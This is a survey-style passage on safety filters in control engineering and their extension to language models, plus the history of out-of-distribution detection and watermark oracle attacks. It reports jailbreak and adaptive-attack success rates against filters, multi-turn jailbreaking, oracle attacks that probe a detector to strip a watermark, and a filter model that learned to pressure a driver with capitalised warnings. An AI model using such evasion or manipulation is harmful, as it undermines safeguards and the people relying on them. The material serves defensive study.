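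### Hamilton–Jacobi reachability

Reachability analysis computes the safe set directly. The designer supplies a model of the plant, limits on the controls and disturbances, and a function ℓ(x) that measures how far a state is from failure. The value of a state is the smallest margin that the system will ever have if the controller does its best and the disturbance does its worst:

V(x) = max over controls, min over disturbances, of the lowest ℓ reached at any time

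The safe set consists of the states where V is at least zero. In the braking example, ℓ is the gap, the best control is full braking, and the gap never falls below 25 m, so V equals h.

For most plants, V can't be written as a formula, so a computer calculates it over a grid of possible states. It starts by setting V equal to ℓ in every cell, then repeatedly replaces each cell's value with the smaller of that cell's ℓ and the highest V the controller can guarantee at the next step. Once the values stop changing, the filter can leave the main controller in charge until V is about to fall below zero, and then apply the action that keeps V highest.

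This gives the largest possible safe set and the fewest interventions, but the computation grows very quickly with the number of variables. With 100 grid points for each variable, the car's speed and gap need 10,000 cells, while the 16 variables of a single simulated F-16 in Mehmood and colleagues' test would need 10³². Engineers now often train neural networks to approximate V, but then the guarantee depends on the network's accuracy.

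### Control barrier functions

A barrier function avoids the grid because the designer supplies a suitable margin h in advance. The filter then permits only actions that satisfy

h′ ≥ −αh

where h′ is the rate at which the margin changes and α is a positive number that the designer chooses. The margin can shrink, but ever more slowly as it approaches zero. If the condition always holds, h at time t is at least h(0)·e^(−αt), which never becomes negative.

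For the car, h′ = −v − va/6, where a is its acceleration. Putting this into the condition gives

a ≤ 6(αh/v − 1)

With a margin of 25 m at 30 m/s, the limit is −1 m/s² for α = 1, so the car must already brake gently. For α = 2 the limit is +4 m/s², and the filter would let the car accelerate towards the traffic. Both are safe if the model is exact, because the limit tightens as the margin shrinks:

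| Gap at 30 m/s | Margin h | Limit on acceleration, α = 1 | Limit on acceleration, α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 m | 25 m | −1 m/s² | +4 m/s² |
| 90 m | 15 m | −3 m/s² | 0 m/s² |
| 80 m | 5 m | −5 m/s² | −4 m/s² |
| 75 m | 0 m | −6 m/s² | −6 m/s² |

A filter of the Simplex kind would impose no limit until the last moment and then brake at the full 6 m/s².

For many machines the condition is linear in the action, so the filter can find the permitted action closest to the proposed one within milliseconds. Finding h is the difficult part. The gap would not work as a barrier function, because its rate of change is −v, and the brakes can't change the speed instantly. Constraints can also conflict. If a lorry follows closely behind, one barrier function may require hard braking while another forbids it, leaving the filter with no permitted action. Mehmood and colleagues point out that such filters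 can then become unsafe.

### Predictive safety filters

A predictive filter searches for a safe sequence of actions at each step instead of computing the safe set in advance. The sequence must start as close as possible to the proposed action, respect every constraint and end in a set of states that the designer knows to be safe, such as a standing car. If the filter finds one, it applies the first action and keeps the rest as a backup. If the search fails, it uses the backup from the previous step. Black-box Simplex works in nearly the same way, except that a separate controller produces the sequence.

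The designer needs a model, the constraints, a final safe set and an initial safe plan. Each plan must also cover enough time to reach the final safe set. The car takes five seconds to stop from 30 m/s, so at that speed a filter that planned only three seconds ahead could not find a plan that ends with the car stopped, and would reject even safe actions.

| Method | What the designer supplies | Guarantee if the model holds | Main cost | How it fails |
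|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hamilton–Jacobi reachability | Model, limits on controls and disturbances, distance to failure | Finds the largest safe set, up to grid error | Computation beforehand, which grows exponentially with the number of variables | Too many variables, or an inaccurate approximation of V |
| Control barrier function | Model and a valid margin h | Stays where h ≥ 0 | Finding h, then a small calculation at each step | No valid h, or no action that satisfies every constraint |
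| Predictive safety filter | Model, constraints, final safe set, first safe plan | Always has a safe plan to follow | A search at every step | No safe plan at the start, or a search too short to reach the final set |

All three filters fail if the model is too optimistic. If the road is wet and the car can brake at only 4 m/s², it needs 112.5 m to stop. Each filter would still calculate a 25 m margin at a point where the car would hit the traffic at 10 m/s even under full braking.

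### The same ideas in the 2016 alignment agenda

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* also proposed ways to explore safely, two of which closely resemble this work. In bounded exploration, a system may try any action within a region where even the worst one would do limited harm or leave time for a rescue, such as when a quadcopter is high above the ground. Trusted policy oversight is the same as Sha's switching rule, published fifteen years earlier. The system may take only those actions from which a trusted policy could recover, so a quadcopter may dive if the trusted policy can still pull it out in time.

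For bounded exploration, the agenda cited machine learning papers on keeping actions reversible and on limiting the probability of large losses, and a robotics paper that Schoellig co-wrote. It likened bounded exploration to H-infinity control and to regional verification, which proves that a system stays within a given region. Jacob Steinhardt, who co-wrote the agenda, had written a paper on regional verification with the roboticist Russ Tedrake in 2012.

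They cited nothing for trusted policy oversight, and Sha is not in their reference list. These omissions are weak evidence of independent development, because their discussion of distributional shift cites two control papers on reachability, from 1999 and 2005. They described reachability analysis as optimising performance on condition that a known conservative policy can always reach a safe region, which is almost the same proposal. So they knew the principle from control theory, even if they had never heard of Simplex. Researchers have since applied it to language-model agents, using a weaker but trusted model to check or replace the actions of a stronger one.

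### Safety filters for conversations

In Bajcsy and Fisac's extension of the safety filter to conversations, the state z is the AI system's internal representation of the conversation and its surroundings, instead of a position and speed. An action may be a word, a sentence or an online purchase. In place of wind, the filter has to withstand a "virtual adversary", an imagined user who responds to every message in the most harmful way that the designer's assumptions allow. The value of a conversation is then

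V(z) = max over the AI's policies, min over the user's behaviour, of the lowest ℓ reached at any time

The filter consists of a fallback policy designed only for safety, a monitor that predicts whether the fallback could still prevent failure after a proposed message, and a rule for replacing messages that fail this test. By Bajcsy and Fisac's theorem, the filtered system never enters the failure set if the conversation starts in a safe state and the monitor is accurate. This holds for any chatbot behind the filter and any user whose behavior fits the assumptions.

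Without those assumptions, the adversary could do anything and might use almost any sentence to cause an injury, so the filter would block almost everything the chatbot could say. Designers can narrow the adversary's choices, for instance by assuming that users never knowingly harm themselves, but the theorem would then not cover the real users who do.

Bajcsy and Fisac acknowledge a more basic objection, that nobody can list all the unsafe states of a conversation by hand. Both ℓ and V depend on those states.

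Bajcsy and Fisac argue that an AI system could learn the unsafe states from several sources. Designers and public bodies can state some general rules. A model trained on the internet already has some common sense about what hurts people. Individual users can report their own needs, such as an allergy, and the system may infer others from their behaviour, such as a topic that distresses them. As anecdotal evidence, they gave GPT-4 a conversation in which a chatbot helps a child make popcorn in a bowl covered with a plate. Its output listed the risks that the bowl might not be microwave-safe, that steam could build up and that four minutes of cooking might be too long.

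The example only partly supports the reply. GPT-4 identified hazards that no one had listed for it, but a filter must also distinguish acceptable advice from unacceptable advice, and one could find three possible hazards in most recipes. The theorem also covers only what the system classifies as a failure. If the system misclassifies a metal bowl as ceramic, it can satisfy the theorem while the microwave catches fire. Bajcsy and Fisac accept that, for the foreseeable future, learned filters will probably offer only statistical assurances, which leave room for rare disasters.

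### Tests of learned filters

The first experiments avoided the objection by using tasks in which failure is easy to define. Pandya, Bland and colleagues, including Bajcsy and Fisac, trained a small language model as a filter called ReGuard (*From Refusal to Recovery*, 2025). In their main test, ReGuard read a text description of a simulated road with obstacles and chose to steer left, right or straight on. It learned from the resulting collisions, without human labels for safe and unsafe text.

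| Driver | Reached the goal safely | Crashed or left the road |
|---|---|---|
| Filter with access to the exact physical state | 85.2% | 13.2% |
| ReGuard | 77.3% | 18.8% |
| Similar model trained on another language model's safety judgements | 44.4% | 55.6% |
| GPT-5 with minimal reasoning | 39.5% | 59.4% |

GPT-5 had no training on the task and almost no time to reason, so the comparison with it is less impressive than it looks. The comparison with the model that learned from another model's judgements is more informative. The success rate was 44.4% with those judgements and 81.9% when the judgements came from the filter with exact physical information. Most of the improvement therefore came from better information about consequences.

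ReGuard's monitor also had a serious weakness. It recognised only 56% of the actions from which its own fallback could not recover. Bajcsy and Fisac's theorem assumes that a monitor predicts which actions those are.

Pandya and colleagues also showed why a filter needs a recovery policy as well as an alarm. They trained a version of LlamaGuard, a widely used safety classifier, to recognise when the next action would cause a crash. Its only response was to stop the simulation, which isn't an option for a moving car. Pairing it with a policy that could steer well did not help much, because it raised the alarm too late. In the braking example, such a classifier would still classify 30 m/s with 40 m to go as safe.

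In a shopping test, the agent had to get a basket's total under $50 by removing at most five items. ReGuard succeeded with seven of eight baskets, and its base model succeeded with five without the special training. GPT-4o also succeeded with seven without that training, so this test provides little evidence about the method.

In a third test, closer to conversation, ReGuard gave written advice to a simulated driver, another language model, whenever the driver's intended action looked dangerous. The driver's success rate rose from 44.9% to 64.2%. For a driver who listened only to urgent advice, it rose from 26.4% to 41.6%. But the researchers had told ReGuard the correct action each time, so they were testing only its ability to persuade. With this second driver, ReGuard learned to stress the danger and write its advice in capitals. Bajcsy and Fisac had warned that others could misuse such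 methods to manipulate people, and this filter worked partly by pressuring the driver.

These filters also enforced one fixed definition of failure. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) describes a robot safety filter that takes its constraints as written instructions, so users can change them without retraining it. When a language model directs a machine, the constraints can often still be physical. The survey *Large Language Models in the Loop* (2026) describes barrier functions that override a language model's commands before they reach the motors, just as the original safety filters overrode the commands of other unverified controllers.

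When the output is only text, the filter has to learn what counts as failure. *BarrierSteer* (Tran, Verma and colleagues, 2026) trained neural networks to separate safe from unsafe responses using a language model's hidden states, the numbers it computes internally as it writes. It used these classifiers as barrier functions b and adjusted the hidden state whenever b became negative. The condition is the same as for the car, b′ ≥ −αb, but α has the opposite effect. The car starts inside the safe set, so a larger α lets it approach the edge faster. *BarrierSteer* acts when the state is already outside, so a larger α forces a faster return.

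They tested the filter on four fairly small models. The figures are the percentages of attacks that produced harmful answers. The ordinary attacks used the same nine methods that supplied the training data, but with new harmful requests. The adaptive attack optimised its prompts against the defended model.

| Model | Ordinary attacks, without filter | Ordinary attacks, with filter | Adaptive attack, without filter | Adaptive attack, with filter |
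|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 19.5% | 0% | 70% | 53% |
| Ministral-8B | 51.2% | 0.8% | 74% | 19.6% |
| Llama2-7B | 6.1% | 1.3% | 72% | 1.6% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 23.9% | 0.7% | 62% | 24.8% |

The filter added only 2.4 milliseconds for each word or word fragment it corrected. General knowledge and mathematics scores mostly stayed close to the originals, but Qwen2's score on school mathematics problems fell from 24.9% to 13%. Raising α from 0.01 to 1 cut the adaptive attack's success on Qwen2 from 24.8% to 2.7%. But at that setting, the model refused 77% of harmless test prompts, up from 29%, and its score on a general knowledge test fell from 56% to 38%.

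The results partly support Bajcsy and Fisac's reply. A system can learn a useful boundary that nobody could have written down and apply it to new harmful requests. But Tran and colleagues state that their guarantee holds only if the learned barriers capture the intended meaning of safety, and that it covers the hidden states and gives no worst-case guarantee about the text. In Brunke and colleagues' terms, the filter encourages safety, which is the weakest of their three levels. The adaptive attack also differs from disturbances in physical control, such as a wet road that can make a braking model wrong, because an attacker searches for the model's errors.

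Tran and colleagues' filter checks one response at a time, but attackers can also steer a model toward harmful output gradually over several messages. *Steering Dialogue Dynamics for Robustness Against Multi-Turn Jailbreaking Attacks* addresses this with a learned barrier function over the state of the whole dialogue. This approach is closer to what Bajcsy and Fisac had in mind.

In *Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin in LLM Text Generation*, Singh, Singh and colleagues (2026) present a filter that keeps a language model's text at least a fixed distance from a toxicity threshold. Without this margin, a filtered model can produce text that stays just below the threshold, where a small classifier error is enough to let harmful text through. The car has a similar problem, because a barrier function lets it creep towards the traffic until there is almost no gap if the driver keeps pressing the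 accelerator. Singh and colleagues proved that text that starts far enough from the threshold never comes closer than the fixed distance. So far they have simulated this only on a small transformer, and a learned classifier still measures the distance.

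## How can a network tell that an input is unlike its training data?

A safety filter designed for a dry road gives no warning when the road is wet. Learned models have a worse version of this weakness. A neural network produces an output for any input, however far from the training data, and a meaningless output looks just like a good one. Process engineers call a prediction far from the training data extrapolation. In 1992 the chemical engineers James Leonard, Mark Kramer and Lyle Ungar published a neural network with extra outputs that estimated whether it was extrapolating and, if it was not, how large its errors were likely to be.

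### A network with a reliability output

*Method and apparatus for pattern mapping system with self-reliability check*, a patent that Kramer, Leonard and Ungar first filed in 1991, explains the design. They started from an existing type, the radial basis function network, in which each hidden unit responds to one small region of inputs. For an input x, unit h has the activation

a_h = exp(−‖x − x_h‖² / σ_h²)

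where x_h is the centre of the unit's region and σ_h its width. The activation is 1 at the centre and falls towards 0 with distance. A clustering algorithm places the centres among the training data, and the network's prediction is a weighted sum of the activations. Most neural networks of the time used units that respond to everything on one side of a boundary, so an absurd input could activate them as strongly as an ordinary one.

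Engineers already had simpler checks, but all of them could accept inputs from regions with no data. One tests whether each input lies between its lowest and highest recorded values. If temperature and pressure always rise together in a plant, a high temperature with a low pressure passes this check, although that combination has never occurred. The Mahalanobis distance accounts for such correlations by measuring how far an input is from the average of the data, relative to their spread in that direction. It suits a single oval cloud of points but works badly when the data are skewed or form separate clusters. Another check tests whether an input lies inside the convex hull, the smallest shape without dents that encloses all the data. If the data form a crescent, the hull also includes the empty space inside the curve.

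Kramer and colleagues instead estimated how densely the training data cover the neighbourhood of each new input. Each unit has a local density

ρ_h = n_h / (K · V_h)

where K is the number of training examples, V_h is the volume of the unit's region, and n_h is the effective number of examples in it, with nearby examples counting more than distant ones. The density at a new input is then

ρ(x) = Σ a_h ρ_h / (Σ a_h + 1 − max a_h)

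The term 1 − max a_h represents the space outside all the regions. Far from every unit, this term is close to 1 and the numerator is close to 0, so the density is also close to 0.

Suppose a plant runs in two modes. Of 100 readings of some quantity, 80 are very close to 0 and 20 are very close to 5. One unit of width 1 is centered on each cluster.

| Input | Distance from the average, in standard deviations | Highest activation | Density |
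|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.45 |
| 5 | 2 | 1 | 0.11 |
| 2.5 | 0.75 | 0.002 | 0.001 |

The plant has never been near 2.5, but 2.5 is within the range of the data and closer to their average than the real cluster at 5. Kramer and colleagues used the highest activation as a second, cruder measure, and treated values under 0.5 as extrapolation. This measure detects the gap around 2.5 but, unlike the density, does not distinguish the well-covered cluster from the sparse one. Kramer and colleagues set the density threshold at the lowest value found at any training example.

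Where there are enough data, the network also outputs a 95% confidence limit for each prediction. Kramer and colleagues repeatedly trained networks with some examples left out and recorded the errors on the missing ones. From these they calculated s_h, the typical error near each unit, and set

CL_h = t · s_h / √n_h

where t is a statistical constant, about 2 for samples of moderate size. If the errors are equally large in both clusters, the limit for the cluster of 20 is about twice as wide as for the cluster of 80. A new input gets an average of the units' limits, weighted by their activations.

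Far from all the training data, this limit approaches the limit of the nearest unit, so an input of 50 would get almost the same error bar as an input of 5. Because the limit doesn't measure extrapolation error, a user has to check the density of the training data around an input before relying on it.

### Tests on a curve and a reactor

In the first test, the network learned a smooth curve from 50 noisy points with x between −1 and 1. The activation measure flagged inputs below −1.27 or above 1.09, and the density measure flagged inputs below −1.1 or above 0.99. The density measure therefore came closer to the true limits, but it rejected valid inputs between 0.99 and 1. When Kramer and colleagues drew most of the points from near x = 1, only the density measure reflected the uneven coverage.

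The second test used a simulated reactor in which a reversible reaction turns a substance A into a product R and gives off heat. The network predicted the concentration of R and the temperature of the reactor from 13 numbers describing the last three minutes. Its 114 training examples came from one simulated hour with feed temperatures between 370 and 430 K. A warmer feed normally produces more R, but when the reactor is above 434 K the reverse reaction takes over and a warmer feed produces less. At those temperatures, a controller that relied on a model of the cooler range would make its corrections in the wrong direction.

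Kramer and colleagues then simulated 15 minutes of normal operation followed by an upward drift in feed temperature of 1.5 K a minute. The network's predictions became inaccurate about 22 minutes into the run. The density fell below its training minimum at about the same time, so it gave no advance warning. The activation measure hovered around its threshold and fell clearly below it only after 30 minutes, about eight minutes after the predictions became inaccurate.

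In a third test, on classifying faults, networks with 9 to 30 units were about equally accurate, but the boundary of the known region was coarse with 15 units and followed the data more closely with 30. An engineer who picks a network for its accuracy may therefore get one that is poor at detecting unfamiliar inputs.

Industrial engineers were interested in this property early on. Stanley (1993), in *Neural Networks for Fault Diagnosis Based on Model Errors or Data Reconciliation*, tried to identify faulty sensors in a simulated network of water pipes. He replaced conventional units with radial ones, partly because they trained about 60 times faster and partly because they let him recognise extrapolation. He also reduced the need to extrapolate by replacing raw flow readings with quantities such as the flow into a section of pipe minus the flow out. In an intact pipe this difference is close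 to zero at any flow, so a flow twice as large as any in the training data still produces an input similar to the training data. This works as long as the engineer's equations hold, usually over a much wider range than the data covers.

### Oil pipelines and a self-driving vehicle

Christopher Bishop, a British neural network researcher, worked on the same problem for pipelines that carry oil together with water or gas. He presented *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation* at a neural network conference in 1993 and published it in a signal processing journal in 1994. He was concerned that companies could not show that a trained network would stay reliable in routine use, and he considered novel inputs an important source of errors. He proposed modeling the density p(x) of the training inputs and distrusting the network's output wherever this density is low.

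The training objective shows why this is reasonable. With plenty of data, a network that minimises squared error is in effect minimising

∫ (y(x) − t(x))² p(x) dx

where y(x) is its output and t(x) is the correct average answer. An error of 10 where the density is 0.0001 costs no more than an error of 0.1 where the density is 1. Training therefore does almost nothing to correct the network where data are rare.

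Engineers can add Bishop's density estimate to any type of network because, unlike the estimate in Kramer and colleagues' network, it does not depend on the network's own units. Density modelling also became part of work on validating neural networks. Fischer's (1997) student thesis at Aston University in Birmingham covered it in connection with Lloyd's Register, which certifies ships and industrial equipment.

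Dean Pomerleau, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, had found a method that needs no density at all. His network steered a test vehicle from camera images of 30 by 32 pixels. In *Input Reconstruction Reliability Estimation*, which he presented in 1992 at NIPS, a leading machine learning conference, he added a second set of outputs and trained the network to reproduce its own input image on them. The network had far fewer hidden units than the image had pixels, so it could not copy arbitrary images. It learned to encode whatever was common in training, such as the edges of a one-lane road. An unfamiliar scene would therefore come out badly, and Pomerleau used the quality of the copy as a measure of reliability:

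r = (mean of I·R − mean of I × mean of R) / (σ_I σ_R)

Here I is the input image, R is the reconstruction, and σ_I and σ_R are the standard deviations of their pixel values. This is the ordinary correlation coefficient. It is unaffected by differences in overall brightness and contrast, which can vary even in familiar scenes.

He trained a network on one-lane roads and tested it on a quarter-mile stretch that changed from a one-lane road to a two-lane street. The reconstruction error, 1 − r, had a correlation of 0.92 with the steering error, measured against a human driver. This is weaker evidence than it seems. Both errors were low on the one-lane part and high on the two-lane part, and a single change of road can produce most of such a correlation.

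The practical results are more convincing. Pomerleau ran several networks side by side, each trained on one type of road, and let the one that best reconstructed its input steer. The vehicle drove on one-, two- and four-lane roads at up to 30 miles per hour, and slowed down when the reconstruction got worse. Amodei and colleagues wrote in 2016 that, as far as they knew, nobody had combined the detection of unfamiliar inputs with control-theoretic methods for falling back on a cautious policy. Pomerleau's vehicle connected a detector to a cautious response, though without control-theoretic guarantees.

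Pomerleau attributed his success to the small number of hidden units and the narrow range of training scenes. A larger network trained on varied images might reproduce an unfamiliar scene well and so fail to flag it. He also worried that having to reproduce irrelevant details could make the network steer worse, although he saw no sign of this in his tests.

In *Error Estimation by Series Association for Neural Network Systems*, Kim and Bartlett (1995) trained a second network to predict the first one's errors and tested the method on diagnosing faults in a nuclear power plant. This gives useful error bars on familiar inputs, but the second network is also learned, so there is no more reason to trust it than the first on an input unlike anything in their training data.

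### Detecting a change over time

All these methods judge one input at a time. Control and signal processing engineers had a separate literature on detecting changes in streams of measurements, even when no single reading looks strange. Willsky (1984), in *Detection of Abrupt Changes in Dynamic Systems*, describes two main families of methods. Some use residuals, the differences between the measurements and a model's predictions. Others run several models of the system at once, for instance one for normal operation and one for each possible fault, to find which fits best, much as Pomerleau later chose between driving networks. By 1988 there was enough work for the French researcher Michèle Basseville to survey it in *Detecting changes in signals and systems*, published in the control journal *Automatica*. A mathematical index lists the survey under control, signal detection and reliability,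 so these fields already shared the subject.

A standard tool is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954 for quality control in factories. Let z be a reading's deviation from normal, in standard deviations. The sum starts at zero, and after each reading it becomes

S(new) = max(0, S + z − k)

where k is an allowance for ordinary variation. An alarm sounds when S exceeds a threshold h.

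Take k = 0.5 and h = 5. While all is well, z averages zero, so S loses 0.5 per reading on average and keeps returning to zero. If the mean then shifts by one standard deviation, S gains 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 per reading on average and reaches the threshold after about 5 / 0.5 = 10 readings. A typical run after such a shift might look like this:

| Reading | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
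| z | 1.4 | 0.2 | 1.9 | 0.7 | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1.6 | 0.3 | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| S | 0.9 | 0.6 | 2.0 | 2.2 | 2.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 | 4.1 | 4.8 | 5.1 |

None of these readings is remarkable on its own. An alarm that sounds whenever a reading exceeds 3 would take about 44 readings on average to catch the same shift, and would give a false alarm about once in 740 readings. The CUSUM is faster and gives slightly fewer false alarms, about one in 940 readings, if the readings are independent and normally distributed. But it is poor at detecting isolated outliers. One reading of 5, which should almost never happen by chance, raises S from zero to 4.5, which is too low to trigger the alarm.

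Later work extended change detection beyond changes in the mean. *Detection of Abrupt Changes*, a book by Basseville and Igor Nikiforov, presents a single framework for detecting changes in any parameter of a system. Basseville's *On statistical change detection for FDI* (2009) includes changes in the vibrations of structures.

Engineers can also apply a CUSUM to a learned model's errors, which can reveal a problem that no check on the inputs would detect. Suppose the catalyst in a reactor slowly weakens. The temperatures and flows stay the same, so every input looks familiar, but the reactor makes less product than the network predicts. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of failure modes, points out that inputs can keep the same distribution while their relationship to the correct answer changes. A density estimate would stay high throughout, but a CUSUM on the difference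 between predicted and measured product would eventually raise an alarm.

This requires somebody to measure the product. Chemical plants do so all the time, but it may take years to find out whether an AI system's medical advice was good. Amodei and colleagues assumed that a deployed system has little or no labelled data. In that case, many methods of dealing with distributional shift rely on the covariate shift assumption, which is that the inputs have changed but the correct answer for each input has not. Amodei and colleagues objected that nobody can test this assumption without labels, so a system built on it may fail without anyone noticing.

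### Out-of-distribution detection since 2016

Deep learning researchers took up the problem under the name "out-of-distribution detection". *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) set the standard tasks and measures. Hendrycks and Gimpel worked mostly with classifiers, whose last step, the softmax, turns a raw score f for each class into probabilities that add up to 1, with no option for "none of these". When they fed random noise to a network that recognises handwritten digits, the network gave its chosen digit an average probability of 91%.

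They found, however, that the top probability is usually even higher for familiar inputs. They measured the chance that a randomly chosen familiar input scores higher than a randomly chosen unfamiliar one, which would be 50% for guessing. The top probability alone reached 95% when a classifier of small colour photographs had to tell those photographs from pictures of scenes, but only 61% when a network that labels parts of speech in newspaper text had to recognise words from blogs as unfamiliar.

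Hendrycks and Gimpel also tried adding a decoder that reconstructs the input, much as Pomerleau had done. They then trained another module on the result, using clean and artificially distorted examples. For a speech recogniser, this raised the average detection score from 80% to 97%. But the background noise it detected hardly affected the recogniser, whose error rate was 29.7% on clean speech and 30.4% on noisy speech. In a control room, such an alarm would be a nuisance. Unfamiliar inputs are not always dangerous, and the ageing catalyst shows that harm can also occur while the inputs look familiar.

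Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, improved on the baseline with ODIN, a method that works on an already trained network. ODIN first divides all the raw scores by a large number T, such as 1,000, before the softmax. Suppose a photograph of a dog scores 10 for dog, 4 for cat and 0 for lorry, while a strange image scores 9, 2 and 2. The ordinary softmax gives the dog a top probability of 0.9975 and the strange image 0.9982. This order is wrong, because the dog's resemblance to a cat lowers its top probability. With T = 1,000, the top probabilities become 0.3351 and 0.3349. These values are useless as probabilities, but they correctly rank the dog above the strange image, because a large T in effect compares the top score with the average of the others.

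In its second step, ODIN changes every pixel slightly in the direction that increases the top probability, the reverse of what an attacker does to fool a classifier. This tends to raise that probability more for familiar images than for unfamiliar ones.

Liang and colleagues set the threshold so that the detector accepted 95% of familiar images, then counted how many unfamiliar ones it accepted. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are collections of small photographs sorted into 10 and 100 classes, and TinyImageNet is another photograph collection.

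| Familiar images | Unfamiliar images | Wrongly accepted, baseline | Wrongly accepted, ODIN |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | TinyImageNet, cropped | 34.7% | 4.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet, cropped | 67.8% | 17.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | Random noise | 95.4% | 0.2% |
| 80 classes of CIFAR-100 | The other 20 classes | 84.1% | 81.1% |

The last row is closest to what worries a safety engineer, a new kind of object in an otherwise ordinary scene. ODIN barely helped in that case. Liang and colleagues also tuned T and the size of the pixel changes on 1,000 images from each unfamiliar collection. A real user would not have such images, although Liang and colleagues report that the choice of tuning images made little difference.

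### Why density fails for images

The density approach of the early 1990s proved unreliable for images. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, credited Bishop with the idea and tested it with modern generative models, which learn the density of whole images. They trained one on CIFAR-10, which contains animals and vehicles, and showed it photographs of house numbers. The model gave the house numbers a higher density than its own training images. A house number took 2.39 bits per pixel value and a new CIFAR-10 image 3.46, where fewer bits mean a higher density. The same thing happened with other types of model and other pairs of collections, though not when the two collections swapped roles.

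If the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR image were independent and normally distributed, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the point of highest density would be a plain grey image, with every number at 0. But a typical image would be about √3,072 ≈ 55 units from that point, and practically none would be near it. A dull image can therefore have a higher density than anything in the training data. Nalisnick and colleagues analysed a simplified model and found support for this explanation, tracing the effect largely to the averages and variances of the two collections. With the 13 inputs of Kramer and colleagues' reactor, the typical distance would be only 3.6, so the problem is much milder.

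*Perfect density models cannot guarantee anomaly detection* (2020) argues that a better model would not be enough, because density depends on how one records the data. Suppose that a plant's pressure readings have a density of 0.2 per bar at 1 bar and 0.1 per bar at 10 bar, so that 10 bar looks more novel. If an engineer records the base-10 logarithm of the pressure instead, the densities become about 0.46 and 2.3, and 1 bar looks more novel even though nothing about the plant has changed. The objection applies equally to the networks of the 1990s, because their designers had to choose the scale of each input, and that choice affected what counted as close to the data.

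### Did deep learning find the idea separately?

Hendrycks and Gimpel gave AI safety as a motive and cited Amodei and colleagues, but not Leonard, Bishop or Pomerleau. Amodei and colleagues did not cite those three either, although they mentioned change detection and cited Basseville's 1988 survey. Liang and colleagues cited a 2014 review of novelty detection from *Signal Processing*, but dismissed the older methods as unreliable for data with as many dimensions as images. Two of the three researchers on that paper worked in an electrical engineering department. A year later, Nalisnick and colleagues cited Bishop directly.

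The missing citations in 2016 are weak evidence of independent development, because machine learning researchers had published the idea themselves. Pomerleau's paper appeared at one of their main conferences, and Kim and Bartlett's in *Neural Computation*, one of their journals. Engineers also borrowed from machine learning. Kramer and colleagues trained their network with a method that Moody and Darken had published in *Neural Computation* in 1989. In the early 1990s, engineers and neural network researchers were often reading the same papers. In 2016, machine learning researchers seem to have returned to a problem from their field's past, with new methods for much larger networks, rather than discovered it a second time. The separate vocabularies lasted for some time, and *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) set out to bring four of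 them together.

The classifiers and detectors of 2016 and 2017 are out of date, so their scores don't show how often a current detector would miss an unfamiliar input. The task has also become harder to define. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that a deployed AI system may get new tools, permissions and users, and that its own actions can create situations it has not met before. It also finds no general rule that a larger shift means a larger risk. If that is right, a single threshold on the distance from the training data, like the one in the 1992 network, cannot serve as the alarm for such a system.

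*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021) proposed detectors that not only flag anomalies but also help operators find their source and judge whether they matter. Engineers who diagnose faults have long expected this. In Stanley's pipeline example, a faulty meter in the middle of the line disturbs two neighbouring flow differences in opposite directions, while a leak disturbs only one, so engineers can tell the two apart. Engineers have since borrowed methods from deep learning. For example, *Image-based Novel Fault Detection with Deep Learning Classifiers using Hierarchical Labels* (2024) uses ODIN to look for new kinds of industrial fault in images.

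## Did signal processing find adversarial attacks separately?

Kramer, Bishop and Pomerleau built detectors for inputs that were unfamiliar by accident, but an attacker chooses inputs deliberately and can make them look ordinary. In 2013 deep learning researchers reported that changes too small for people to notice could make a neural network misclassify a photograph, and they called the altered images adversarial examples. Signal processing engineers had been studying a very similar attack on programs that detect digital watermarks since 1997.

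### How a watermark detector works

A digital watermark is a faint pattern that a publisher hides in an image, film or recording to identify it later. Quiring, Arp and Rieck (2017), in *Fraternal Twins*, describe a simple scheme in which the marked image is

x̃ = x + w

where x is the list of the original pixel values and w is a secret random pattern. The detector multiplies each pixel by the matching value of w and adds up the results. If the total exceeds a threshold, it reports a watermark.

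Suppose an image has 128 × 128 = 16,384 pixels, with brightness from 0 to 255, and w raises or lowers each pixel by 3 at random. Averaged over all the pixels, the pattern adds 3 × 3 = 9 to the detector's score. The random signs in w mostly cancel out the picture's own light and dark areas, so if brightness typically varies by 50 around its average, the picture shifts the score by only about 1.2. A threshold of 4.5 therefore separates marked from unmarked images quite reliably.

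To remove the mark, an attacker has to bring the score down from 9 to 4.5. The smallest change that does this is subtracting half of w, which alters each pixel by 1.5. Random changes of the same size would typically move the score by only 0.035, so the attacker needs to know the direction of w, which is secret.

But the detector can reveal the direction. In an oracle attack, someone submits altered copies of an image to the detector and learns from its yes-or-no answers. Ingemar Cox and Jean-Paul Linnartz discussed the danger of public detectors in 1997. In *Analysis of the Sensitivity Attack against Electronic Watermarks in Images*, Linnartz and van Dijk (1998) calculated that each experiment reveals up to one bit of information about the watermark, and proposed a way to reduce the leak by orders of magnitude. The pattern in the example consists of 16,384 random signs, so an attacker would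 need at least 16,384 answers to learn all of it, which is not many for a computer. The threat was practical because copy protection often put the detector in a device that customers owned. A researcher writing on the technology blog Freedom to Tinker (2006) recalled that he and others had used oracles to analyse MediaMax and SDMI, two music protection schemes.

### The smallest change that crosses a boundary

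A watermark detector divides all possible images into marked and unmarked ones, just as a classifier might divide them into cats and dogs. Quiring, Arp and Rieck, in *Forgotten Siblings*, the 2018 version of their paper, wrote the two attacks in the same notation:

| | Fooling a classifier f | Removing a watermark from the view of a detector g |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | An ordinary input x | A marked image x̃ |
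| Problem | Minimise d(t) subject to f(x + t) = y\* | Minimise d(t) subject to g(x̃ + t) = y⁻ |
| Goal | y\*, the class the attacker wants | y⁻, the answer "no watermark" |

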